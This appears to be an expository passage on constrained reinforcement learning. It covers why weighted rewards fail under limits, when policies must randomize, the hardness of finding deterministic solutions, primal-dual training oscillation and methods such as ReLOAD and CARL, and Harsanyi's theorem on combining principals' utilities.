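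A designer who knows the whole model can avoid the fallacy by not fixing a penalty weight. Each limit adds one linear condition on the table of state and action counts, so the problem is a linear program. Standard solvers handle it efficiently, and the solution gives the right probabilities for randomizing. Training algorithms for constrained problems usually keep adjusting the weight instead. In language-model tuning, a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from a reference model's output probabilities, can break the tie.

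### How much randomness is enough

The best policy in the two-state problem randomizes between two actions in one state. More generally, according to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996), a problem with K limits has an optimal memoryless policy that uses at most K more actions than a deterministic one. With one limit, the policy needs to randomize between only two actions in a single state and can be deterministic everywhere else.

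Such a policy may return to that state, and randomize again, any number of times. Feinberg and Shwartz also prove that some optimal policy becomes deterministic and memoryless after a finite number of steps, and that the number of limits bounds the total amount of randomizing it does before then.

Another option is to choose a deterministic policy by lottery at the start. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) shows how to split a randomized policy into deterministic ones. With K limits, an optimal lottery needs at most K + 1 deterministic policies. This agrees with Luo and Pappas's bound, since one reward to maximize and K rewards to limit make K + 1 objectives. The paper also shows that the policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state, so the lottery is between close variants of the same behaviour.

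Their splitting formula gives the odds. Suppose a policy randomizes between two actions in one state and takes the first with probability $x$. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the expected discounted numbers of visits to that state if the policy always took the first action there or always took the second. The equivalent lottery picks the first version with probability

$$g = \frac{x/n_1}{x/n_1 + (1-x)/n_2}.$$

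This is the reverse of Luo and Pappas's conversion, applied to discounted totals. For example, suppose the two-state process continues, with $γ = 0.5$ and $b = 3/4$. The expected discounted number of visits to the left state is 1.5 under a policy that always stays and 0.75 under one that always moves. A policy that stays with probability 2/3 at every step therefore has the same expected scores as an even lottery between those two policies.

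The individual runs are very different, though, which matters to anyone who judges each run separately. Under the lottery, a run that starts on the left either leaves at once or never leaves. When the policy tosses a fresh coin at each step, a run may stay for three steps and then leave, and it is certain to leave eventually. Denardo and colleagues note that, in some problems, no lottery over deterministic memoryless policies reproduces the path probabilities of a randomized memoryless policy.

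A problem can also need less mixing than its number of limits suggests. The sensor scheduler has three budgets, one for each of the two sensors and one for all transmissions together. Only two of these are independent, because the total is the sum of the two sensors' transmissions. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* proves that the lottery needs at most one more policy than the number of independent limits that bind at the optimum. Three schedules are therefore enough, and the scheduler can pick one at random, once, at the start.

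### Finding the best deterministic policy is hard

A designer who refuses to randomize gives up some value and also has a much harder problem to solve. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also yield fast methods for a huge class of problems that have no known fast method.

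The proof uses a classic puzzle about whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to the start. In Szepesvári's version, each point is a state, each link is an action, and the system earns 1 whenever it leaves the starting point. With four points and γ at 0.5, a route that visits all of them comes back every four steps and earns

$$1 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^8 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^4} = \frac{16}{15}.$$

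Two limits, one lower and one upper, then require the total to equal 16/15. A deterministic memoryless policy can meet both only by returning every four steps. It cannot visit another point twice on the way, because it would then repeat the same loop forever. Any deterministic policy that meets the limits therefore solves the puzzle, so even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

Lotteries over policies make the limits easy to meet, but meeting them this way doesn't help solve the puzzle. Suppose one policy returns every two steps, for a total of 4/3, and another never returns, for a total of 1. A lottery that picks the first with probability 1/5 and the second otherwise has an expected total of exactly 16/15, although neither policy visits every point.

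*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives an even simpler reduction, from the knapsack problem. The system goes through a list of items and takes or skips each one, with a limit on total weight. The paper uses the reduction for limits on the probability of going over budget, but the argument also covers a limit on expected weight, because a deterministic policy always takes the same total weight.

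Suppose the items are worth 6, 10 and 12, weigh 1, 2 and 3, and the limit is 5. The best deterministic choice is the last two, worth 22. If the limit applies only to the average weight, the system can always take the first two and take the third with probability 2/3, for an expected value of 24. This solution is easy to find by sorting the items by value per unit of weight and adding them in that order until the limit is reached. The system needs to randomize only whether it takes the last item added, as Feinberg and Shwartz's result for a single limit would suggest.

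The hardness result concerns exact solutions in the worst case, and there are practical ways around it. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* converts the search into a mixed integer program, a standard problem with good general solvers. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, settled a question open for nearly 25 years by showing that an algorithm can approximate the best deterministic value as closely as desired in polynomial time.

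McMahan's method swaps the goal and the limit by looking for the lowest-cost policy that reaches a given value. It treats the value still to be earned as part of the state, and rounds these value targets to keep their number manageable. Rounding can lose a little reward, but the policy stays within budget. The method works for a limit on expected cost, on the cost of every possible run, or on the running cost at every moment. It does not cover limits on the probability of overspending, or several kinds of limit at once, because good approximations for those are provably unattainable.

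### Why a single reward cannot express the limit

Szepesvári used the example to challenge the *reward hypothesis*, reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single reward. With one reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal. A single reward on the same states and actions can therefore make $p = 2/3$ optimal only by making every policy optimal.

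In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which assumptions about preferences the hypothesis requires, and reply that constrained goals violate two of them. One is the *independence axiom*, under which someone who prefers A to B should also prefer any lottery containing A to the same lottery with B in its place.

The two-state problem already contains a violation, because mixing the same alternative into both options reverses the preference between them. On its own, staying on the left is better than moving, because moving breaks the limit. If each option is mixed evenly with a start on the right, the mixture with staying scores 0.5 on both rewards, and the mixture with moving scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The mixture with moving is now better, because it meets the limit and has the higher value.

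The other assumption is *continuity*, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be starting on the right, B be staying on the left, and C be moving. A lottery between A and C has a first reward of 1 at any odds. If A has at least an even chance, the lottery is within the limit and better than staying. At lower odds of A, it breaks the limit and is worse than staying, so no odds make the two equally good.

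Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained goals fall outside the hypothesis, since it holds for preferences that satisfy their axioms. This defends the hypothesis by narrowing it. Whether the narrowing is reasonable depends on what the limit is for. A factory with an annual emissions allowance has an ordinary reason to care about the total, so a clean month can reasonably offset a dirty one. The reversal looks much worse if the second reward measures harm to whoever is present in each run.

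*Lexicographic* objectives put one goal first without these reversals. They rank policies by the first goal and use the second only to break exact ties. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences that satisfy the usual axioms except continuity have this form. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) build on his theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They prove that, for finite problems with discounting, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal from every starting point, just as with a single reward. They attribute the difference from constrained problems to the fact that lexicographic preferences give up the continuity axiom but keep independence.

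If the second reward takes priority in the two-state problem, the best policy is always to stay, whatever the value of $b$. This policy is deterministic and does not depend on where runs start, but with $b = 3/4$ it earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. A constrained designer would reach the same policy by raising the lower limit on $V_1$ from 0 to 0.25, the highest achievable level. More generally, a limit set at the highest achievable level leaves no surplus to trade away, so the policy does not need to randomize.

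Shakerinava and colleagues suggest lexicographic objectives for safety requirements that should never be traded for other goals. In one of their examples, the shortest path to an agent's target crosses an unsafe region. If time in the region is penalized, or capped at a limit above zero, the agent cuts through part of it, while a lexicographic objective makes it go around. They concede that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that people would not trade off at all, which may be uncommon. Under such an objective, a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk outweighs any gain on the second goal, and few real safety rules are that strict.

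### Accounting for a coin toss

Szepesvári himself raises the main practical objection to randomizing. If a die roll determines what each website visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable, whether anyone can reproduce the decision, and how to explain it. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes.

Randomizing at every step causes erratic behaviour within a run. Choosing a policy by lottery at the start avoids this, but the designer has to repeat the lottery for each run. If the designer draws once and keeps the result permanently, there is a one-in-three chance of installing the policy that always moves, which breaks the limit on average for as long as it is in use.

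Reproducibility depends mostly on keeping records. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a system that chooses support for students, such as a call from a tutor or a reminder, and always takes the highest-scoring action. Identical inputs therefore give identical decisions. The paper recommends this approach because it provides a complete audit trail, which sampling from a language model does not. But Szepesvári points out that carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers can also help with reproducibility. If the operator stores the number used for each decision, an auditor can rerun the choice and get the same result.

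Accountability and explanation are harder. "The number was above 0.67" explains how the system decided, but gives the person affected no reason why they were treated that way. A deterministic model has this problem too. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that a trained model always gives the same output for the same input, but the process that produced it is random. A different training run might have produced a model that rejects someone this one accepts.

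Randomizing can reduce errors in *fair classification*, where a program accepts or rejects people subject to a limit on how unequally it treats different groups. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small example in which both groups must have the same acceptance rate. The only deterministic rules that comply are to accept everyone or to reject everyone, and each is wrong half the time. One randomized rule complies and is wrong only 3/8 of the time. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that randomized classifiers can also be harder for applicants to game than deterministic ones, but warns that existing regulations may restrict their use.

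### Details that can replace the coin

A designer may be able to get the benefits of randomizing from a deterministic policy. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, study *atomless* problems, in which no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action. Including a continuous measurement in the state, such as an exact temperature, can make a problem atomless. They prove that for every policy in such a problem, including randomized ones, there is a deterministic memoryless policy with exactly the same expected score on every objective.

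The two-state problem shows why this works. Suppose each start on the left comes with a reading $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that has no effect on the rewards. A policy that stays when $u$ is below 2/3 and moves otherwise is deterministic, but it has the same expected scores as the coin because the reading supplies the randomness. Dvoretzky and colleagues had already proved the one-step case. Extending it to long processes is much harder because each action changes which states come later.

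The theorem holds for a fixed starting distribution, so it does not restore a policy that is best from every start. It also requires continuous detail. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) shows that without such detail, a lottery over at most $d + 1$ deterministic policies can still match any policy's scores on $d$ objectives, even in very general state spaces. In practice, fairly fine detail is usually close enough. If $u$ takes 100 equally likely values and the system stays on 67 of them, the policy meets the limit and has a value of 0.4975 instead of 0.5.

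Such a rule is reproducible but hardly easier to justify, since a decision that depends on an irrelevant temperature is as arbitrary as a coin toss. It can also treat nearly identical cases in opposite ways. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) proves bounds on how closely a deterministic classifier can approximate a randomized one. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) reports that the earlier paper's construction typically gives similar people very different predictions, and looks for replacements that avoid this. People may also be able to manipulate the rule by learning which readings lead to acceptance and changing their own, which they could not do with a fair coin.

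Details that affect the rewards are much more useful. Suppose moving from the left reduces the second reward by $2u$ instead of always by 1. The average reduction is unchanged, so a policy that flips a coin and ignores $u$ still gets 0.5. But the system can now use its surplus on the moves with the smallest reductions. With $b = 3/4$, it has enough surplus to move whenever $u$ is below about 0.58, which raises the value to 0.68. This rule is deterministic, and there is a sensible reason for each decision.

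The tie also disappears. With a weight of about 0.87 on the second reward, moving is worthwhile exactly when $u$ is below 0.58, and a tie remains only at the borderline value, which has probability zero. Fixing the right weight therefore now selects the right policy. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) uses a similar approach when an application requires a deterministic classifier. It learns the weight on the fairness limit, holds it fixed and takes the best classifier at that weight, accepting that accuracy may drop or the limit may be slightly exceeded. The size of the error depends on how many cases are tied at that weight. In the original two-state problem, every start on the left is tied, and any deterministic choice either breaks the limit or gives up half the value.

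## Constrained agents in training: what the experiments found

When a designer does not know the whole model, the system has to learn a constrained policy by trial and error. The usual method is *primal-dual training*, which adjusts the Lagrange multiplier while the policy learns. The final policy often violates the constraint or gives up much of the reward, even when the average over all of training is close to ideal.

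### Why training goes round in circles

Each round has two steps. First the policy improves on the current weighted reward, $r_0 + \lambda r_1$. Then the multiplier responds to how the policy did against the limit $c$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda - \eta\,(V_1 - c)\big).$$

The multiplier rises when $V_1$ falls short of the limit, which gives the second reward more weight in the next round, and falls when $V_1$ exceeds the limit. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes.

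The two-state problem with $b = 3/4$ and a limit of zero shows what goes wrong. Always moving breaks the limit, and always staying achieves only half the available value. Suppose the step size is 0.4, the multiplier has reached 0.95, and the learner finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round.

| Round | Multiplier | Best policy at that multiplier | $V_0$ | $V_1$ | Next multiplier |
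|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.95 | Always move | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.15 | Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.05 | Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Average | | | 0.50 | 0.00 | |

After the third round, the multiplier returns to 0.95 and the cycle repeats. The average scores exactly match those of the best constrained policy, but no single round comes close to them. The policy the designer ends up with depends on when training stops.

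The average is a policy lottery, because a designer who saved the policy from every round could pick a round at random and run its policy to the end, and the expected scores would equal the averages over training. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) explains that standard results in game theory guarantee that such averages converge to a solution when both sides use suitable learning rules, such as gradient steps on a table of visit counts, but there is no such guarantee for the last policy. Training of this kind therefore produces the optimal lottery, including its odds, but a designer who keeps only the final policy loses the lottery.

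Smaller changes to the policy do not cure the problem. With $p$ again the probability of staying, the weighted score in the two-state problem can be rewritten as

$$V_0 + \lambda V_1 = 0.5 + 0.75\,(\lambda - 1)\big(p - \tfrac{2}{3}\big).$$

The policy's gradient, its direction of improvement, depends only on how far $\lambda$ is from 1. The multiplier's gradient depends only on how far $p$ is from 2/3. So if $p$ reaches 2/3 while $\lambda$ is still too high, $p$ keeps rising. By the time $\lambda$ has fallen to 1, $p$ is too high, so $\lambda$ keeps falling. Moskovitz and colleagues repeat a short proof that, in a game of this form, each simultaneous gradient step moves further from the solution. At a step size of 0.4, the distance from the solution here grows by 4.4% a step until $p$ reaches 0 or 1.

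### A patrol that no fixed weights produce

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that moves between a base and two regions it has to monitor. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. One optimal policy is to choose between the two possible moves with a fair coin at every step, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

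Suppose a designer gives a step at the base a weight of 1 and a step in each region a weight of its own. If both regional weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the regions. If either weight is above 1, the best policy stays forever in the region with the higher weight. If both equal 1, all policies score the same, including the one that never leaves the first region. No linear combination of the rewards makes the coin-tossing policy the only best one.

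A lottery at the start meets these limits in expectation. For example, the agent could shuttle between the base and the first region with probability 2/3 and stay in the second region with probability 1/3, so that it spends an expected third of its time in each place. But every run leaves one region permanently unwatched, so the lottery would be useless to anyone who wants both regions monitored.

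Calvo-Fullana and colleagues remedy this without such a lottery by treating the multipliers as part of the state. They draw states and multipliers at random and train one policy that takes both as inputs, so that it learns a good response to every possible weighting. The multipliers follow the update rule only once the agent is in operation. They then rise or fall depending on the rewards the agent has collected, and the policy changes its behaviour accordingly.

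The running system therefore alternates among policies over time, much as the submarine fleet's owner could alternate dives. It uses the multipliers to track how far the agent has fallen short of its required time in each region. As long as a multiplier stays above zero, it is proportional to that shortfall. In the three-place test, with rounds of ten steps and a step size of 0.5, a multiplier of 1 meant that the agent was 20 steps behind.

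Under their main theorem, the long-run averages within a single run meet every limit with probability one, and the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies all the limits with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that each round gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run averages, though a more technical version relaxes the last assumption. The policies used along the way may not be optimal, and the multipliers must keep being updated for the guarantee to hold. A region can also go unwatched for a while even when its long-run average meets the limit, which could matter a great deal if there is a fire there.

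In the three-place test, the agent spent exactly a third of its time in the first region on average, but not in any of the last 20 rounds, which are the ones Calvo-Fullana and colleagues plot. The policy switched in the same round that the multiplier crossed 1. They also ran ordinary primal-dual training, which met the limits on average too, but its policy took about 8,000 rounds to switch after the multiplier crossed 1 because it had to relearn what to do each time. The ordinary method used much smaller steps, so the delays are not directly comparable, but it would have to relearn at any step size.

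The larger test used a square area with four regions, which the agent had to monitor for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. After a million training iterations, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the agent 100 times for 200,000 steps each. Every run met all four limits, and the average time in each region was well above its minimum. This is good evidence for the part of the theorem about limits, but it is no evidence about the reward because the researchers set the main reward to zero. The limits also required only half of the agent's time, and the test did not include a comparison with fixed weights.

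They mention averaging the policies from all the rounds as an alternative, but storing every network is usually impractical. The method of averaging also matters. Suppose the agent shuttles between the base and the first region for two thirds of the rounds and stays in the second region for the rest, returning to the base when it needs to switch. Over long stretches, it spends a third of its time in each place. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in each state, weighted two to one, instead produces a policy that spends about 46% of its time at the base, 31% in the first region and 23% in the second, which breaks both limits. The two junctions showed the same difference between picking one policy at random to follow throughout and picking again at every step.

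### Settling on one stochastic policy

Averaging the networks' parameters would avoid the storage problem, but it does not work either. Moskovitz and colleagues tested averaging on a two-state problem in which the agent may collect at most half of the available reward. The average over training converged to the solution when they stored the policy as a table, but not when they averaged the parameters of a small neural network, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its parameters.

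ReLOAD makes the last policy converge instead. It replaces each gradient with an *optimistic* one, which is twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The ordinary gradient points along the circle around the solution, and its change since the previous gradient points inward, so adding it bends the path toward the centre. In the two-state problem with a step size of 0.4, the optimistic version eventually moves the policy and multiplier about 5% closer to the solution at every step, while the ordinary version moves them 4.4% further away.

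The policy and the multiplier both need the correction, because Moskovitz and colleagues prove that training fails to converge on some problems when only one of them is optimistic. Stabilizing only the multiplier, as several earlier methods do, would be easier because the policy's learning algorithm could stay unchanged. With neural networks, ReLOAD also has to keep one earlier copy of the network that estimates values, so that it can compare old and new estimates on the same data. This still takes much less storage than keeping a whole history of policies.

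ReLOAD's policy and multiplier converge together, with the multiplier settling at the correct fixed value. This differs from the scalarization fallacy, though it may look similar. Many policies may be optimal at the final multiplier, but only some of them also leave the multiplier unchanged, and ReLOAD converges to one of those.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives two methods that reach a single policy. The regularized method adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a penalty on large multipliers. These additions break the ties and leave exactly one solution, which differs slightly from the original one. At the regularization strength used in the paper's main test, 0.08, the method would settle on staying with probability 0.56 instead of 0.67 in the two-state problem, and would miss the limit by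 about 0.08. The designer can compensate by training against a slightly stricter limit, and Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable margin keeps the final policy within the true limit.

Their second method is optimistic but updates the policy differently from ReLOAD. It takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient to take the real step from the original position. In theory, it needs only about $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ iterations to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, while the regularized method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$, ignoring logarithms. Halving the error therefore takes the regularized method about 64 times as many iterations. The proof for the optimistic method requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state, and all optimal policies to share the same state-visit frequencies.

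Ding and colleagues tested the optimistic and regularized methods on one randomly generated problem with a fixed random seed. The optimistic method reached the best possible value, 8.16, and met the limit. The regularized method also met the limit, with a slightly lower value. An ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating, and its last policy broke the limit. A method that damps only the multiplier avoided the oscillation but ended with a much lower value.

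The regularized method was sensitive to its settings. Regularization strengths of 0.1 and 0.05 removed the oscillation, while 0.01 gave a better reward but let the oscillation return. A step size one tenth as large reduced the oscillation again but slowed learning. The experiment is a useful demonstration of the theory, but one small random problem can't show how often the methods would succeed elsewhere. Ding and colleagues found the value of 8.16 with a linear program, which would also have given the optimal policy directly.

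These methods are not evidence that lotteries perform badly, since in a finite problem the best lottery still matches the best stochastic policy in expectation. Oscillation is a fault of the optimizer, which designers can work around with a lottery or remove with a method whose last iterate converges. The case for randomizing comes from problems like the patrol, where provably no deterministic memoryless policy meets the limits, however it is trained. The practical advantage of a single stochastic policy is that the designer has only one network to store and inspect.

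### Fixed weights and ReLOAD on simulated robots

Moskovitz and colleagues also ran larger tests on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that researchers use to compare learning algorithms. In one task, a two-legged walker must walk while keeping its height under a limit. With ordinary primal-dual training, the walker switched between walking upright, which exceeded the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but didn't move it forward. With ReLOAD, the walker learned to move forward on its knees.

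The oscillation was hard to see in a learning curve averaged over several training runs. Each run swung between extremes, but the runs were at different points in the cycle, so their average looked stable. A designer who trains and deploys one agent gets the behavior of a single run, not the average.

The same pattern appeared in a smaller game, where the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball and may spend only a short time on the left side of the screen. With the ordinary method, the agent either caught the ball but stayed too long on the left, or obeyed the limit by ignoring balls that fell there. With ReLOAD, it stayed to the right until the last moment, then crossed over and caught the ball.

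These compromises resemble C at (6, 6), a single policy that does well on both goals. An agent that can walk on its knees is better than one that lies down half the time and ignores the limit the other half.

Moskovitz and colleagues then chose five tasks in which ordinary training oscillates. For comparison, they averaged the multipliers at the end of several ordinary training runs on each task and trained a new agent with its weights fixed at that average. The table gives the mean task reward over eight runs, followed by the mean amount by which the agents exceeded the limit. The excesses are comparable only within a row.

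| Task and limited quantity | Ordinary primal-dual: reward / excess | Fixed multiplier: reward / excess | ReLOAD: reward / excess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker, height | 361 / 5.5 | 528 / 154 | 592 / 39 |
| Reacher, velocity | 450 / 117 | 914 / 178 | 962 / 210 |
| Walker, velocity | 441 / 151 | 933 / 502 | 569 / 153 |
| Quadruped, torque | 567 / 558 | 200 / 359 | 768 / 615 |
| Humanoid, height | 686 / 577 | 0 / 45 | 650 / 521 |

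The fixed multiplier behaved much as the two-state problem would suggest. On the walker with a velocity limit, it earned the highest reward but exceeded the limit by more than three times as much as the other methods did. On the humanoid, it earned no reward. The multipliers were estimates from unstable training runs, and near a tie a small error is enough to push a learner to one extreme or the other. Still, on the reacher, a simulated arm, the fixed multiplier earned twice the reward of ordinary training, but exceeded the limit by more.

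Moskovitz and colleagues report that ReLOAD was the best method on all five tasks, but this depends on their measure, which is the task reward minus a fixed weight times the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. On the reacher task, that weight works out at only about 0.11 per unit, so ReLOAD's larger excess lowered its score very little. ReLOAD exceeded the limit by more than ordinary training did on four of the five tasks, though on one of these the difference was within the margin of error. If the limit is meant strictly, several of these results are unimpressive. They show that ReLOAD finds better compromises at a given weight and oscillates less, but they don't show that its final policies obey the limits.

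The measure also makes it hard to compare ReLOAD with a lottery. The average reward over eight runs is the expected reward from picking one of the eight final agents at random. But the excess doesn't reflect how far agents stay below the limit, while under a limit on the lottery's expected total, agents below the limit could offset those above it. A fair test would be to save policies throughout training, choose among them at random, and compare the lottery's average on the limited quantity directly with the limit.

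Fixed weights do much better when a limit is extreme. Moskovitz and colleagues explain why using a cap on a quantity that can't be negative. If the cap is zero, the multiplier can only rise, until reducing that quantity dominates everything else. If the cap is the highest possible value, the multiplier falls to zero and the limit stops mattering. Either way, the multiplier doesn't oscillate, and the problem is almost an ordinary one with a single reward. For example, any fixed weight above 1 solves the two-state problem when its limit is 0.25.

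Moskovitz and colleagues also ran a larger comparison on an existing benchmark, the Real-World RL Suite. They found that its limits had been set at extreme levels to avoid oscillation. They compared ReLOAD with an agent that used one tuned, fixed weight, on three tasks with twelve settings each. In the six easiest settings for the walker, the fixed-weight agent earned about 982 and never exceeded the limit, while ReLOAD earned about 977 and exceeded it by 15 to 36.

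The order reversed when the limits were harder to satisfy. In the three hardest walker settings, the fixed-weight agent still earned a reward of about 979, but exceeded the limit by roughly 400 to 435. ReLOAD exceeded it by about half as much or less, and earned between 784 and 896. The clearest difference came in one of the harder settings for a four-legged robot, where both methods earned more than 997, but the fixed-weight agent exceeded the limit by 452 and ReLOAD by less than 1.

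This is good evidence against using one weight for every setting, but weaker evidence against fixed weights in general, because a heavier weight might have worked in the harder cases. The two agents also used different underlying learning algorithms, so the multiplier was not the only difference between them.

### Solving for the weights first and the odds second

Weighted sums can handle most of a constrained problem, but they are not enough on their own. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) uses them in CARL, a planning algorithm for problems in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost while keeping other expected costs within limits. For example, an aircraft might need the route that uses the least fuel while avoiding bad weather and arriving on time.

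CARL first searches for the best weights. For each set of weights, it solves an ordinary problem with a single cost and checks how far the solution is over or under each limit. These differences determine which way it changes the weights, as in primal-dual training. At the final weights, it collects every action that belongs to some optimal deterministic policy and solves a set of linear equations and inequalities to find how often to use each one. Limits with a positive weight must be met exactly.

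The method works because every deterministic policy in the optimal mixture must also be optimal for the weighted problem. At the right weights, the mixture's weighted cost equals the lowest that any policy can achieve. That cost is an average over the policies in the mixture, so it can equal the minimum only if each policy's weighted cost does too. Once the policies that tie for the lowest weighted cost are known, the only remaining step is to find the probability of using each one.

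In Deep Sea Treasure with a limit of ten expected steps, the first stage would find the penalty per step at which the nearest site, 1 step away, and the farthest, 19 steps away, score equally. The second stage would choose each with equal probability, for an average of ten steps. A designer who stopped after the first stage would have the right penalty, but only a policy that takes 1 step or one that takes 19.

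Schmalz and Trevizan report that CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark problems, while the best existing methods solved 808. CARL was on average ten times as fast as its strongest competitor on the groups of problems that every algorithm could solve in full. It is fast partly because it solves single-cost problems, for which efficient search algorithms already exist, and partly because it reuses each solution as a starting point for the next set of weights.

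CARL's usual search changes one weight at a time and can get stuck short of the optimum. This happened rarely in the experiments, and it can be detected because the resulting policy then has a higher cost than the weighted problem implies. CARL can switch to a slower search that is certain to converge. However, the approach needs a known model and depends on finding all the tied policies. A neural network trained at the final weights would normally supply only one.

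## Two principals, one machine: Harsanyi's theorem and its limits

So far, all the goals have belonged to one owner. A machine can also serve several people, or *principals*, who want different things, as when two companies share a security system or a couple shares a household robot. Each principal's utility then takes the place of an objective. The designers can have the machine maximize a weighted sum of the utilities, or toss a coin to decide whose utility it will maximize.

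The best-known argument for the weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose the principals and the group all choose consistently under uncertainty, and the group never overrides a unanimous preference. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the principals' utilities.

### What the theorem assumes

Utilities here measure strength of preference using lotteries. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, and is indifferent between a certain apple and a lottery with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. If a coconut has a utility of 0 and a banana has a utility of 1, an apple has a utility of 0.6.

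Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain that such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms. Two are independence and continuity, which constrained goals violate. The others are completeness, which requires that any two prospects can be ranked, and transitivity, which rules out circular preferences.

Harsanyi's theorem applies these axioms to each individual and also to the group. It adds a unanimity condition called *ex-ante Pareto*. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. "Ex ante" means that the condition compares prospects before chance has settled the outcome. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, adds that the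 theorem also takes for granted that everyone uses the same probabilities. Under these premises,

$$U_{\text{group}} = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + \dots + w_n u_n,$$

apart from a constant that affects no choice. The weights are the same in every situation.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs very little mathematics. Suppose Bob also likes bananas most and coconuts least, and values a strawberry at 0.8. The group's scale runs from 0, when both people get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. We want to find the group's utility $x$ for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

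The proof compares two coin tosses. With the first coin, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. With the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Both coins give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry. Neither has reason to prefer one coin, so by unanimity the group must be indifferent too.

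The first coin is worth $x/2$ to the group. To value the second, let $w_A$ be the group's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and $w_B$ its utility for the reverse. When Bob gets a coconut in any case, only Ann's view matters, and she finds an apple exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana. Her apple alone is therefore worth $0.6\,w_A$ to the group, and Bob's strawberry alone is worth $0.8\,w_B$. Setting the two coins equal gives

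$$x = 0.6\,w_A + 0.8\,w_B,$$

which is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

The argument depends mostly on the comparison of the two coins, which is also the easiest step to dispute. The second coin always leaves someone with the worst fruit, while the first treats Ann and Bob much more alike. Someone who cares about equality in each outcome will prefer the first coin, even though each person's prospects are the same under both. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept unanimity when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are uncertain, which would block this step. Others reject the independence axiom for the group on grounds of fairness.

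The proof also assumes that every combination of individual outcomes is possible, such as an apple for Ann with a coconut for Bob. Harsanyi relied on this assumption in 1955 but did not state it explicitly until 1992. The theorem holds without it, but the weights may no longer be unique. If a shared machine's actions nearly always affect both principals together, the principals' choices may therefore fit many sets of weights.

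Harsanyi's original version used a weaker condition, that the group must be indifferent whenever everyone in it is, which allows negative weights. Pitis chooses this version because a group might want a sociopath's preference for an option to count against it.

No version of the theorem determines the sizes of the weights or shows that the utilities measure how well off people are. Amartya Sen raised the second point in the 1970s. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with five units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with ten units and another with none have a total of about 3.2. A weighted sum of utilities can therefore favour equal shares quite strongly, and does so whenever the individuals are averse to risk.

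### Gains that a group leaves unclaimed

A group might try to avoid Harsanyi's conclusion by denying that it has to satisfy the axioms. Committees and alliances often have no consistent ranking of prospects, and it isn't obvious why they should want one.

The best reply appeals to the principals' own interests. *A fungibility theorem*, an online essay that develops an argument by Stuart Armstrong, assumes only a list of values to promote and the ability to choose at random today between any two policies for the rest of the future, with no assumption about how the group ranks anything. The supporting-line argument then applies, so a group whose policy doesn't maximize any weighted sum of these values could switch to another policy and give every member more of what they want.

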